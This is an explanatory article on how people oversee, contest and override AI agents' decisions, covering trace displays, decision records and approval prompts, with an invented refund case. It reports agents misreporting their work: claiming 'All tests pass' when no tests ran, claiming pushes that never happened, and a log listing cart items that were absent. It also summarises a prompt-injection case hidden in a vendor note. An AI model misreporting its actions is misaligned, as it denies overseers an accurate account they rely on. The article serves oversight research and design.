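# Contesting and Overriding Decisions Made by AI Agents: Interfaces and Organisations

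## What it means to override or contest an agent's decision

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that turns a goal into steps and carries them out through tools such as browsers, databases or payment systems. Unlike a chatbot, which only answers questions, an agent told to "deal with this return" looks up the order, reads the refund policy, checks the warehouse record, and then issues or refuses the refund. Agents make mistakes. Some people who disagree with an agent's decision have the power to change it, and the rest have to ask someone who does.

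It can be hard to identify which of an agent's decisions to change. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes a trial in which the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office vending machine. Claude found products the staff wanted but lost a trivial amount of money over the month, because it kept selling novelty metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them. No single output was the mistake, so anyone correcting Claude would have had to work out which of the month's choices to undo.

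### The refund case, and what counts as a decision

In an invented example, a customer of an online retailer buys a coat and a pair of boots, returns the boots and asks for her €140 back. The retailer's agent compares the weight of the return parcel, 1.7 kg, with that of the whole order, 3.2 kg. It wrongly concludes that the parcel is half empty because it doesn't account for the coat, which she kept. The agent refuses the refund, flags her for fraud in a database that the retailer shares with its payment company, closes her account and emails her about "irregular return activity", all in less than a minute.

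The customer would probably count the refusal, the flag and the closure as three decisions. The agent's log would contain far more steps. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) illustrates the scale with a test of Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents. Researchers asked it which two US cities where presidents were born lie farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages to answer, and the log ran to 7,230 words. In the refund case, the weight comparison would be one step in a log like that, and it hardly looks like a decision, although everything else in the case depends on it.

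A reviewer also cannot just judge each step separately. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Malicious instructions hidden in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool is permitted, the recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, but sending the file is forbidden because of what the agent copied into it several steps earlier.

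So the sensible unit is a change the agent makes in the outside world, together with the earlier steps that produced it. Shi and DiFranzo (2026) use a similar unit in *When Agents Act Unwatched*. They follow one state-changing act from the permission behind it to the means of challenging it, and they note that a step which only reads data may need no interruption. Counted this way, the refund case contains three main decisions, all based on one faulty comparison. Paying the €140 would fix the first decision but leave the customer marked as a fraudster.

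### Who can change a decision, and who has to ask

The operator is the person or organisation that gives an agent its task and can change its settings, here the retailer. The overseer is the person the operator assigns to watch the agent or review its decisions, such as a team lead in customer service. One person can be both, as a programmer using a coding agent usually is. The affected person is subject to the decision and usually has no access to the agent. An agent's error may harm someone other than the person who started it. In one of Shi and DiFranzo's examples, a booking agent cancels another passenger's travel. The operator can then have a complete technical record while the passenger has not been notified of the action and has no way to refer to it.

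Overriding a decision means using authority to replace, block or reverse it. Contesting a decision means challenging it and asking for reconsideration without having that authority. An appeal is a challenge that follows a set procedure and ends in a reviewer's decision. If an agent closes a customer's account, a team lead who reopens it is overriding the decision, while a customer who writes in to object is contesting it. Job titles don't determine who can override a decision. A support worker who agrees with the customer but lacks the system permission to reopen accounts can only contest the decision too.

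Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, define contestability as providing information that someone can use as a basis for demanding that a past decision be revoked, where "revoked" also covers review, correction and a rerun. They deliberately define it more narrowly than Alfrink and colleagues, whose account covers the whole relationship between the people a system judges and the people who control it. They also distinguish contestability from recourse, which is advice on getting a better result next time. For the customer, recourse would be advice to return whole orders in future, which is no use to her because it presupposes that the agent was right.

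Huang and Grote also distinguish evidence strong enough to trigger a review from evidence strong enough to overturn the decision, and they adopt the lower standard for contestability. A postal receipt for 1.7 kg might be enough to reopen the refund case. The receipt together with the product page listing the boots at 1.6 kg should be enough to overturn the decision. An organisation that demands the stronger evidence before it will look at a case effectively offers no review, because the customer doesn't know that weight was the issue.

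Information alone won't get her money back. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) emphasises procedure and describes contestation as "a credible second look", meaning an impartial reconsideration within a set time, followed by an explanation and a remedy. According to *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026), when an AI system harms identifiable people, those people usually begin the challenge themselves. If they never learn that an agent acted, there may be no challenge.

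### Why an agent is harder to correct than a score

Older decision software often produced one output, such as a credit score. Checking it could be difficult, since the model behind it might be opaque, but the reviewer knew where to look and could replace the figure with another. In Passi and Singh's terms, the user of an agent delegates discretion as well as action, meaning the judgement about which procedure to follow. They use "goal-plan-execution gap" for the difference between what an agent is asked to do and what it does. The model turns a goal into a plan and the tools turn the plan into actions, and errors can occur at either step. In the refund case, the goal (settle returns, watch for fraud) and the plan to check the parcel's weight were both reasonable, but the agent pulled the wrong number for comparison when it carried out the plan.

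An agent's result can look right even when its method is wrong. Passi and Singh watched a biology laboratory test agents on data about how fruit flies move when a light goes on and off. One agent was supposed to average the speeds for each fly and then across the group. Instead, it used a single fly to represent the group, and the answer passed the automatic check because that fly happened to move at close to the average speed. The lead researcher called it "numerically right but methodologically wrong". A reviewer who looked only at outputs would have approved it, and would have kept approving the method until a less typical fly led to a wrong answer.

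Speed makes this worse because, as Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, agents generate intermediate steps and outputs faster than users can meaningfully review them. Gardhouse and colleagues also note that restoring an earlier state requires a clearly defined safe state to return to, which may not exist once an agent has done something irreversible. The retailer can reopen an account in seconds, but it can't unsend the email. If the payment company has already acted on the fraud flag, deleting the retailer's own entry won't undo that.

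### Four conditions for effective oversight

Passi and Singh argue that oversight works only under four conditions.

- **Knowledge:** the overseer understands what the agent can and cannot do, and how it tends to fail.
- **Observation:** the overseer can see and interpret the agent's steps, assumptions and tool use as well as its final output.
- **Control:** the overseer can direct the agent, for example by limiting its tools and data or by requiring confirmation for certain actions.
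- **Timely intervention:** the overseer can pause, redirect, roll back or shut down the agent before errors compound.

Intervention depends on the other three. Suppose the team lead in the refund case has a pause button. If she doesn't know that the agent sometimes confuses an item with an order, she has no reason to look at weights. If her screen shows only "processing return", she can't see an account closure coming. She could press the button at random, or on every case, or never, and none of these is oversight. Passi and Singh nonetheless found that the builders of the agents they observed mostly supplied means of intervention, sometimes control, and much less of the other two. They suggest a mundane reason: a confirmation prompt is easier to add than a usable account of what the agent has done. (Prompts bring a problem of their own in approval fatigue, the decline in attention that comes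 from answering many of them.)

Passi and Singh drew the framework from fieldwork and earlier literature, and did not test its conditions one by one. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that bears on observation. It gave 36 people Python programming tasks and a coding agent that produced correct code, code with a visible failure, or code with a silent defect that passed the available checks. Participants readily spotted the visible failures but often missed the silent defects, and were often highly confident when they did. Each participant worked with all three kinds of code, so a general lack of diligence is a poor explanation. Some ran generic checks that could not have exposed the fault, and others had evidence of it but misread it, which is a failure of knowledge more than of observation.

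### Automation bias and the irony of automation

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. Mosier and colleagues, cited in the hiring study *Michael is better than Mehmet*, divide the resulting mistakes into omission errors, where people miss a problem because the system failed to flag it, and commission errors, where they follow its wrong advice. A team lead makes a commission error when she confirms a "fraud" verdict despite having the postal receipt open on her desk. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the medical review *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the very experienced.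 The system was a simulation that gave wrong suggestions in 12 of the last 40 cases, so the figures don't carry over directly to a hospital. People who ignore a system, however, lose the benefit of its correct advice. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, correct alerts cut prescribing errors by 58.8%, while incorrect support raised them by 86.6%. Effort seems to matter too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when doing so took extra work, which with an agent may mean reading several thousand words of log.

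Bainbridge described the irony of automation in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and flight decks. The more advanced an automatic system is, the more may depend on the human who has to step in when it fails, yet automation weakens that person's ability to do so. Designers automate what they can and leave people to monitor the system and take over when needed. But skills decay without use, and people learn how a process behaves only by working with it. Monitoring is also difficult. Bainbridge cites studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective visual attention on a source where little happens for more than about half an hour. If the computer decides faster than a person can, using more information, the person also cannot check in real time that it is following its rules, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task". Mitchell and colleagues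 apply the argument to AI agents, though they describe the evidence there as still emerging, and much of it concerns AI use in general. In the refund case, a team lead who once judged thirty returns a day now sees only the occasional disputed one, and after a year she may no longer know what a suspicious return looks like. One of Bainbridge's remedies was to make the computer decide by methods and at a pace that a person can follow, even if that is less efficient. It is hard to persuade people to accept this for agents, since they buy them largely to avoid having to follow the work.

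### Where someone can step in

The refund case offers four openings. Passi and Singh's names for the work at the first three are steering, real-time monitoring and post-hoc auditing.

| Point | Who acts | What they could do in the refund case | What gets in the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the action | Operator | Bar the agent from closing accounts, or require a person's consent to a fraud flag | Someone has to foresee the kind of error |
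| During the action | Overseer | Notice the wrong weight and stop the agent before it sets the flag | The run takes less than a minute |
| After the action | Overseer or operator | Pay the €140, remove the flag, reopen the account | The email has gone and the payment company has seen the flag |
| On appeal | Customer, then a reviewer | Send the postal receipt and ask for a fresh decision | The customer doesn't know what the agent held against her |

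The first three points all depend on the retailer's own staff noticing something. Only the appeal is open to the customer, and public documents disclose the least about it. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 research papers, technical documents and governance texts on agents and similar systems. Records of what the agent did were clearly present in 37. A checkpoint before a consequential action was clear in 6, a means of recovery in 2, and a route for challenging an action in 1, which came from general work on contestable AI and described no running agent. One researcher did the primary coding, the sample was hand-picked, and companies may have controls they don't publish, so the counts cannot show how many deployed agents lack an appeal route. But a customer with a closed account and a vague email knows only what the company has chosen to tell her.

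## Showing and recording what an agent plans and does

The retailer's team lead can learn more about the refund case than the customer can, but only what the software displays or stores. The display has to be short enough to read in time to affect the decision, while the record has to be complete enough for someone to work out months later why the agent closed the account. Many agent products use the same long list of steps for both, and people tend not to read it.

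### What an overseer's screen can show

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes Magentic-UI, a research interface for an agent that browses the web, runs code and handles files. The interface puts most of the possible displays on one screen. The user types a task and gets an editable plan. As the agent works, each action appears as a line of text, and finished groups of actions collapse under short summaries. A second panel shows the agent's browser live, and the user can take it over. The panel also keeps screenshots, which open from an icon beside the matching action. A "Final Answer" appears at the end. The text and screenshots make up the trace, the step-by-step account of an agent's plans, reasoning and actions that the software shows to a person.

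**The plan** comes before the agent has done anything, so objecting to it takes little effort. But it covers only a small part of the work. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared what coding agents planned, did and reported in a public collection of 5,851 sessions with real developers. The typical plan had six steps and the typical session 59 actions. In the 2,646 sessions with a recoverable plan, agents abandoned 27.7% of the planned steps on average. Developers were no more likely to rewrite the agent's code when it had left the plan, so an alarm for every deviation would mostly waste the overseer's time. In the refund case, the plan contained nothing to object to.

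The live view helps only someone who is watching. When Magentic-UI worked out the cost of aquarium tickets for a family, it assumed the family didn't live in Washington State, where residents can pay less. Two of the 12 people who set this task noticed, one after a prompt from Magentic-UI and the other because they happened to be looking at the right moment.

A live display works better if it shows one thing that the overseer knows how to judge. In the fruit-fly laboratory that Passi and Singh observed, the lead researcher checks an analysis of leg movements by plotting the left and right legs together. A walking fly's legs alternate, so if the two lines rise and fall together, something has already gone wrong. The plot still looks plausible, however, when an error shifts every label by one video frame. For returns, a similar display could show the parcel's weight beside the listed weight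 of the items the customer said she was sending back, so the team lead would have seen 1.7 kg next to 1.6 kg.

**The trace** holds the most detail and takes the most effort to read. Several of the software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) skipped the agent's displayed reasoning or gave up on it, and one said that following it closely made them "more of a maintainer of AI". This is a pity, because the trace often contains evidence of an error. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that 72% of failed runs contained something that contradicted the error before the failure occurred, and that in 88% of those, no agent acted on it. So in roughly 63% of all failed runs, the evidence was available but no agent used it.

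An overseer can know that a contradiction exists without knowing where to look for it. The same study examined 44 runs in which a checking step had wrongly approved something. The original faults included wrong decisions, invented facts, misread observations and information garbled between agents, and each would have required a different check. The trace can also misreport the agent's actions. One Magentic-UI user ordered a pizza, garlic puffs and fries, and believed a log entry saying that all three were in the cart when it held only two items.

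People read an agent's summary rather than its full log, and the summary leaves out nearly everything the agent did. In Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's sessions, the agent's closing report referred to about one action in eleven. A language model given only the report and asked to reconstruct the kinds of action taken scored 0.20, where 1 is a perfect match. Some omission is unavoidable, since a report that mentioned every action would be as long as the log. The larger problem is that reports can include claims the log doesn't support. In one session the agent reported "All tests pass" after searching through the test files without running any tests. In another it reported pushing changes to a shared server, but the log contained no such command.

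When an agent did what it had planned, its report followed the log. The further it departed from the plan, the more its report resembled the original plan. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich don't infer any intent to deceive, and their data cover only coding agents, mostly a single product. Still, when an agent departs from its plan, neither the plan nor the report is a reliable guide to what it did.

An agent's final answer is more useful if it lists the assumptions behind it. "Assumed that the parcel contained the whole order" would have exposed the refund error. Such a list is hard to produce, because an agent that fills a gap without noticing won't report it. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a separate AI monitor could find these choices. Part of the test used real coding sessions, cut off just before the user objected to something the agent had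 decided. Even with the evidence organised for them, eight models scored between 0.28 and 0.52 out of 1 at identifying that decision. An automatic list of assumptions will probably be incomplete, and an empty list isn't good evidence that the agent assumed nothing.

**The difference from the previous state**, or diff, shows what has changed and nothing else. Mitchell and colleagues recommend letting the agent finish a logical unit of work and then showing all its changes together, so that the overseer can judge related actions as a group. For the refund case the diff would be short:

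- refund: pending → refused
- fraud flag: none → set
- account: open → closed

A team lead who saw these three lines might well ask why a customer lost her account over one returned pair of boots. But the diff omits the weight comparison, because reading data changes nothing, and it omits the email unless someone decides to count a sent message as a change.

Programmers have long reviewed diffs, but agents make this harder. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at one large company. The developers found agent-written code difficult to review, and some coped by treating passed tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. Sun and colleagues showed that this can fail by planting 500 changes in working software, each of which altered documented behaviour while the existing tests still passed.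 One change made a program that scored answers use approximate similarity instead of exact matching, which changed what the score meant.

### Three studies of one interface

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues studied whether people can find an agent's errors from displays like these. Each of their three studies had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm who already knew something about agents.

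In the opening study, participants gave Magentic-UI three tasks at once: put a Hawaiian pizza in a shopping cart, list every tuna appetiser on a recipe site, and calculate what a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Among completed attempts, the person and the agent together got one of nine pizza orders wrong, five of ten recipe lists and ten of twelve aquarium calculations. The most common aquarium error, which occurred six times, was that the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the correct figure. Many participants checked only the final result, or looked further only if something in it seemed odd. One saw that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website but decided to trust it anyway.

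The next study compared three trial designs, which the researchers built by hand around finished runs.

- **Flowchart** drew the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows.
- **Citation** gave a written justification of the answer, with underlined phrases that opened the relevant screenshots.
- **Specification** listed the requirements that a correct answer had to meet, ticked or unticked, followed by the assumptions the agent had made.

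Each participant judged three answers per design, two of them wrong. Participants correctly judged the wrong answers 39% of the time with Flowchart, 52% with Citation and 65% with Specification, which works out to 9, 12 and 15 judgements out of 23. They also took longest with Specification, at about 525 seconds per answer compared with 390 for the others. Each design had its own tasks, so easier questions may explain some of the gap.

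Participants' comments are more informative than the ranking. Those who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. Flowchart provides an overview of that process, but the error was usually in how the agent had carried out a step, which the overview left out. People using Specification, however, complained that they had lost track, and they went back to the full trace more often than with the other designs. When asked which display would best help them check an answer, participants ranked the original Magentic-UI first, although it came last for overall preference.

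The final interface therefore combined the two approaches, keeping the full trace and adding a list of requirements, each marked with a green tick (met), a yellow question mark (unknown) or a red cross (contradicted). The assumptions were listed below the requirements. Clicking any item highlighted the matching text and screenshot. Twelve new participants judged four answers with the original display and four with the new one. Half of the answers were wrong, and there was a soft limit of five minutes per answer.

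| Measure | Original display | New display | Hedges' g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time per answer, all answers | 233 s | 221 s | −0.29 | −1.95 to 1.26 |
| Time per answer, where people found the error | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence (1–7), where people missed the error | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

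With the new interface, people found errors faster but were barely more accurate, and they felt more confident when they were wrong. The published percentages and averages imply that participants missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, so the new interface didn't help this group catch more errors. They also imply that participants made only two more accurate judgements out of 48, both on correct answers that people using the original display had rejected.

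The green ticks may be part of the reason. The researchers based them on the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met got a tick. Someone who might have hesitated over a long trace saw a list with every item confirmed. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that this could have raised confidence, though they didn't test the ticks separately. They also note that participants could use a browser and many redid the task themselves, which may have made the results for the two displays more similar. Several said they wouldn't do this in everyday life.

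### What twelve people can show

Hedges' g expresses the difference between two averages in units of the spread of the scores, which puts seconds and confidence ratings on a common scale. For two separate sets of scores, the calculation is:

d = (M₁ − M₂) / s

g = d × (1 − 3 / (4(n₁ + n₂ − 2) − 1))

M₁ and M₂ are the averages, s is the pooled standard deviation, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of scores. The factor in the second line shrinks d slightly, because small samples tend to exaggerate it. Where people found the error, they took 41 seconds less on average with the new display, and the pooled standard deviation was about 62 seconds, so d is −0.67. With 13 judgements on each side, the factor is about 0.97, which gives −0.65. The table rows that cover all answers use a paired version, since each person tried both displays. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8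 a large one.

The intervals are more informative than the estimates. The interval for the time taken to find errors runs from a very large saving to a slight loss. The interval for accuracy runs from a moderate decline to a large improvement, so the study found no clear improvement in this group but can't establish that the design leaves accuracy unchanged. The rise in misplaced confidence is the only result in the table whose interval excludes zero, and it does so by 0.01. Even that margin is generous, because the formula treats the 22 missed errors as independent although they came from at most 12 people.

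A study of this size can reveal a large improvement and is good at showing how people make mistakes, but it can't settle which of two decent designs is better. The result about confidence is best treated as a warning to be tested on a larger group, ideally one that isn't made up of technology workers.

### Hidden defects and misplaced confidence

The coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues was larger, with 36 programmers, and quantified a similar gap between confidence and accuracy. Participants fixed the hidden defect in 28 of the 71 usable tasks that had one (39%). Of the 43 misses with a confidence rating, 34 (79%) were rated 4 or 5 out of 5. Participants who caught the defect were hardly more confident than those who missed it, so a manager learns little by asking overseers how sure they are. Time was a better signal, as participants spent 10.8 minutes on the tasks they got right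 and 5.8 on those they got wrong, although some of the extra time must have gone on the repair.

Most failures to fix a defect occurred because people checked the wrong thing, not because they checked nothing. One task asked for a running total of a member's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example wouldn't reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should come to zero. Participants went beyond the compulsory automatic check in 65 of the 71 tasks, but only 35 tasks included a check of the task's own requirements that produced evidence capable of exposing the defect. Participants misread that evidence in five of the 35 tasks, and in four they recognised the defect but failed to fix it. They fixed two more defects by other routes.

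Dissanayake and colleagues also looked at whether a visible failure makes people more careful afterwards. When a hidden defect came immediately after a task that had visibly failed, participants fixed 12 of 24 (50%). When one correct task came in between, they fixed 1 of 11 (9%). The difference was narrowly significant (p = 0.046), and Dissanayake and colleagues call it suggestive. The 24 tasks came from 12 people and the 11 from only six, and one more fix in the smaller group would have doubled its rate. The tasks also varied in difficulty, with success rates from 8% to 75%. Overall, participants caught hidden defects about as often at any point after a visible failure as before it (40% against 39%). If the effect holds up, people overseeing a reliable agent will rarely see the failures that make them more careful, and will soon become less careful again after each one.

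### What a display should do differently

Overseers need to see the outcome compared with the stated requirements, because an account of the process reassures people even when one of its steps is wrong. Each requirement should also come with the evidence that it was met. If the team lead sees "Parcel matches the returned items: 1.7 kg received, 1.6 kg expected", she can judge the match herself, whereas with only a tick she has to take the agent's word.

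The display should state what the agent assumed and what it looked for but couldn't find. One participant in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' second study ranked the Specification design first because it showed what the agent couldn't find, while the other designs conveyed "confidence in the result when there really wasn't any." The display should also mark unknowns and contradictions with different symbols. If the retailer's agent couldn't find a list of the items being returned, that is a reason to ask the customer, not evidence of fraud.

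Software should check the agent's summary against the raw log before anyone reads it. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich propose linking a claim about an action ("refunded €140") to the command that carried it out, and a claim about an outcome ("the parcel is half empty") to the action that verified it. The interface would mark any outcome claim that no action had verified. A program could flag "All tests pass" in a session where no test ran, without understanding the code. Linking findings to their sources also improved most of the automated monitors' scores in Sun and colleagues' tests, though the monitors still missed a great deal.

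These three remedies are unproven. The final Magentic-UI design already had requirements and assumptions, and its users missed as many errors as before. It lacked evidence independent of the agent's own account, so the check against the raw log is the most promising of the three, but none of these studies tested it with human overseers.

### The decision record

A decision record stores the data, rules, model version and actions behind one decision, as they stood when the agent made it. Passi and Singh warn against asking the agent to supply this record afterwards, because models' explanations of their own behaviour can be incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect. The software that runs the agent should instead write the record as each step happens.

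*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) says an audit log should capture the task, the authority behind it, the inputs and outputs of each tool, the chain of delegation, the results of any policy checks, and links from each action to its causes. The record below applies that list to the refund case and adds what a reviewer would need if the customer appealed.

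| Field | Entry in the refund case | What it lets a reviewer do |
|---|---|---|
| Case and time | Order and return numbers, start and end of the run | Match the record to the customer's complaint |
| Task and authority | "Settle returns, watch for fraud"; the team that owns the agent; its permission to refuse refunds, set flags and close accounts | Ask whether the agent should have been able to close accounts |
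| System version | Model, instructions and tools, each with its version | Find other cases with the same fault |
| Rules in force | The refund and fraud policies as worded that day | Judge the decision by the rules that applied |
| Data used | Parcel, 1.7 kg, from the warehouse scale; whole order, 3.2 kg, from the order file | Spot the wrong comparison |
| Data not found or not consulted | List of returned items; product page giving the boots as 1.6 kg | See what would have changed the result |
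| Assumptions | The parcel should contain the whole order | Test the assumption against the customer's account |
| Actions | Every tool call and its result, in order, including failures | Retrace the run without relying on a summary |
| Stated reason | "Parcel half empty", marked as text the agent wrote | Compare the explanation with the actions |
| Checks and approvals | Automatic rules applied; for any human approval, the person, the exact screen, the options and the time spent | Judge whether anyone really reviewed the decision |
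| Changes | Refund, flag and account status, before and after | Identify everything that needs correcting |
| Messages and recipients | Text of the email; time at which the payment company received the flag | Contact everyone who acted on the error |
| Later events | Complaints, corrections and reversals, added without altering earlier entries | Confirm that the repair was complete |

The entry for missing data is the hardest to fill. Software can easily log a search that returned nothing, but it has no record of a page the agent never opened. The retailer would have to state in advance which sources a fraud decision requires, so the software can list those the agent skipped.

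A record is also useless as evidence if the agent, or someone who has broken into it, can rewrite that record. Surapani and colleagues recommend storage that accepts new entries but no changes, and that mathematically ties each entry to the one before so that alterations can be detected. The record also puts the customer's personal data at risk by gathering it in one place. Surapani and colleagues suggest encrypting selected fields, restricting access by purpose and limiting how long the organisation keeps the data. A retailer that rents its agent from a vendor may not hold the logs, so Passi and Singh want organisations to secure access to them before adopting the product. Matching logs across organisations, such as the retailer and the payment company, remains an unsolved problem.

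A record that a person approved a decision does not show what that person saw or why they approved it, though some organisations may think it is enough. Suppose the retailer did require approval, and its log contains only the team lead's name, the time and "approved". She may have seen both weights and made the same mistake as the agent. Her screen may have shown only "Complete this return?", so that she had no idea an account closure would follow. Or she may have seen a clear warning and clicked past it because forty more were waiting. The log entry would be identical in all three cases, but the first would call for a better comparison, the second for a better prompt and the third for a lighter workload.

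A digital signature wouldn't help. Surapani and colleagues explain that it proves someone with the right key gave authority, but not that the person understood and intended the particular action that followed. They call this the intent gap, and it widens when a person approves a broad goal and the agent chooses the steps. In a 2026 industry survey they cite, only 28% of organisations could even trace their agents' actions to a responsible human across all their systems. The approval line also omits the two weights, so nobody could discover the faulty comparison from it.

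## Asking permission before an agent acts

An approval prompt asks a person for consent before the agent takes a particular action. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) reviewed the public documentation of 21 agent products in April 2026 and found that 15 used such prompts while the agent was running. In the refund case, the retailer could have made the agent ask the team lead before setting a fraud flag. Whether that would have helped the customer depends on what the prompt showed and how many other prompts the team lead had already answered that day.

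### What happens at a prompt

First, a product needs a rule for when to ask permission. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked before every file change and every command. Other products confine the agent to a sandbox, a sealed-off working area, and ask only when it needs access to something outside. According to Wang and colleagues, Anthropic reported that sandboxing cut Claude Code's prompts by 84%. Some products ask only about commands that match a list of dangerous patterns, and some let the user write the list. A shorter list means fewer interruptions but lets more harmful actions through. For instance, a rule about spending money wouldn't have stopped the retailer's agent from closing an account.

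The prompt then has to describe the action. Some products show little more than "Allow this action?", and most coding agents show the raw command, from which the reader often can't tell what will happen. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to remove old build files and recompile. The agent proposes the standard command, `make clean && make`, but a separate file, the Makefile, determines what "clean" deletes. In one workspace it deletes the build folder, and in another it deletes the source code and the project's entire history. The user would see the same prompt in both. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) links 31 of 290 incident reports to uninformative prompts and 80 to users who had switched prompts off.

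Better permission prompts help. Hossain and colleagues gave 80 volunteers 12 permission requests each, half of which broke the user's original instructions. Each volunteer saw one of four prompt designs.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
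| Details, original instruction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence spelled out | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Showing the exact details of the action cut unsafe approvals by about 11 percentage points, as did showing the original instruction with the full log. Spelling out the consequence ("the attachment was built from raw invoice rows") may have helped further, but with 20 people per design the difference could be chance. With the best prompt, people still approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests and took twice as long to answer as with the plainest one.

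The last part of a prompt is the set of choices, which must at least include allow and deny. Some products also let the user edit the action or explain the refusal. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends distinguishing between refusing one action and refusing the whole approach. Someone who won't let an agent delete a folder probably doesn't want it to delete the folder with a different command.

Many products also offer "always allow", which widens the agent's permissions over time. A user tired of approving Python scripts can add a rule that allows any command beginning with `python`. That rule also covers scripts the agent writes later, which could delete files or send them elsewhere. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some commands without a prompt by June 2026. Most of these rules were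 broad: 5% allowed any command, and another 43% allowed a whole programming language, which is nearly as permissive. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks off.

Few products let users narrow an agent's permissions after granting them; Wang and colleagues found only two. Michael and Roesner (2026) tested five commercial agents for *How Agents Ask for Permission* and found no way within Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, to withdraw access to a folder once they had granted it. New sessions started without the permission, but old ones kept it and stayed in the app's history.

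### Approval fatigue

In the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?*, 47.7% of the software practitioners who answered the permission questions said they read prompts carefully, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. The true share who read carefully is probably lower, and the share who have become less careful is probably higher. One interviewee complained that prompts defeated the purpose of a fast tool, because "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

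According to Anthropic's usage data, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. Most commands are harmless and deserve approval, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading the prompts. Users may also reject plans more often because they want a different approach than because they see a danger. Still, the contrast suggests that people engage when they are asked about something they have an opinion on.

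Anthropic tested whether people would notice a dangerous command by having a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, though approving it did nothing. The testers stopped 143 of these commands, or 13.6%. A classifier, a model that judges whether each action should go ahead, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. People stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

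Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that people approved, and that people blocked 6 that the classifier allowed. By subtraction, people and the classifier both blocked the same 137 commands (143 − 6, or 937 − 800).

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

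The testers caught only 5% of the commands that the classifier missed, compared with 15% of those it caught. Adding human review to the classifier would therefore have raised the number of commands caught from 937 to 943, or from 89.0% to 89.6%.

This calculation assumes that people would be no more attentive with a classifier's help, although they might be, since they could see fewer prompts. But the classifier allowed the 116 missed commands, so people could catch them only by reviewing everything it allows, which would restore all the prompts. Even at the early-session rate of 17%, people would have caught about 20 of the 116.

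### How far to trust the tester study

Anthropic was measuring its own product and published the results a week before making it the default. The testers weren't working on their own code, so they would have lost nothing if a folder was deleted. A developer with a real database at risk would probably check commands more carefully. The fall from 17% to 5% compares different people at different points, because each tester saw only one dangerous command. Some of those who had already answered 50 prompts may have clicked through them quickly from the start.

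In other experiments, people were much more alert. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated day of 18 agent actions, such as booking a ride or replying to an invitation. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, and participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, people shown the plainest prompt blocked 45% of unsafe requests.

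The most likely explanation is that bad requests were more common in some studies than in others. Half of the requests in Hossain and colleagues' experiment were bad, as were 39% of those in Yan's, while Anthropic's testers encountered one bad command in a whole session. People who often encounter bad requests have a reason to watch for more. Real agents mostly propose harmless actions, so in this respect Anthropic's study is closer to ordinary use, even though its testers had less at stake.

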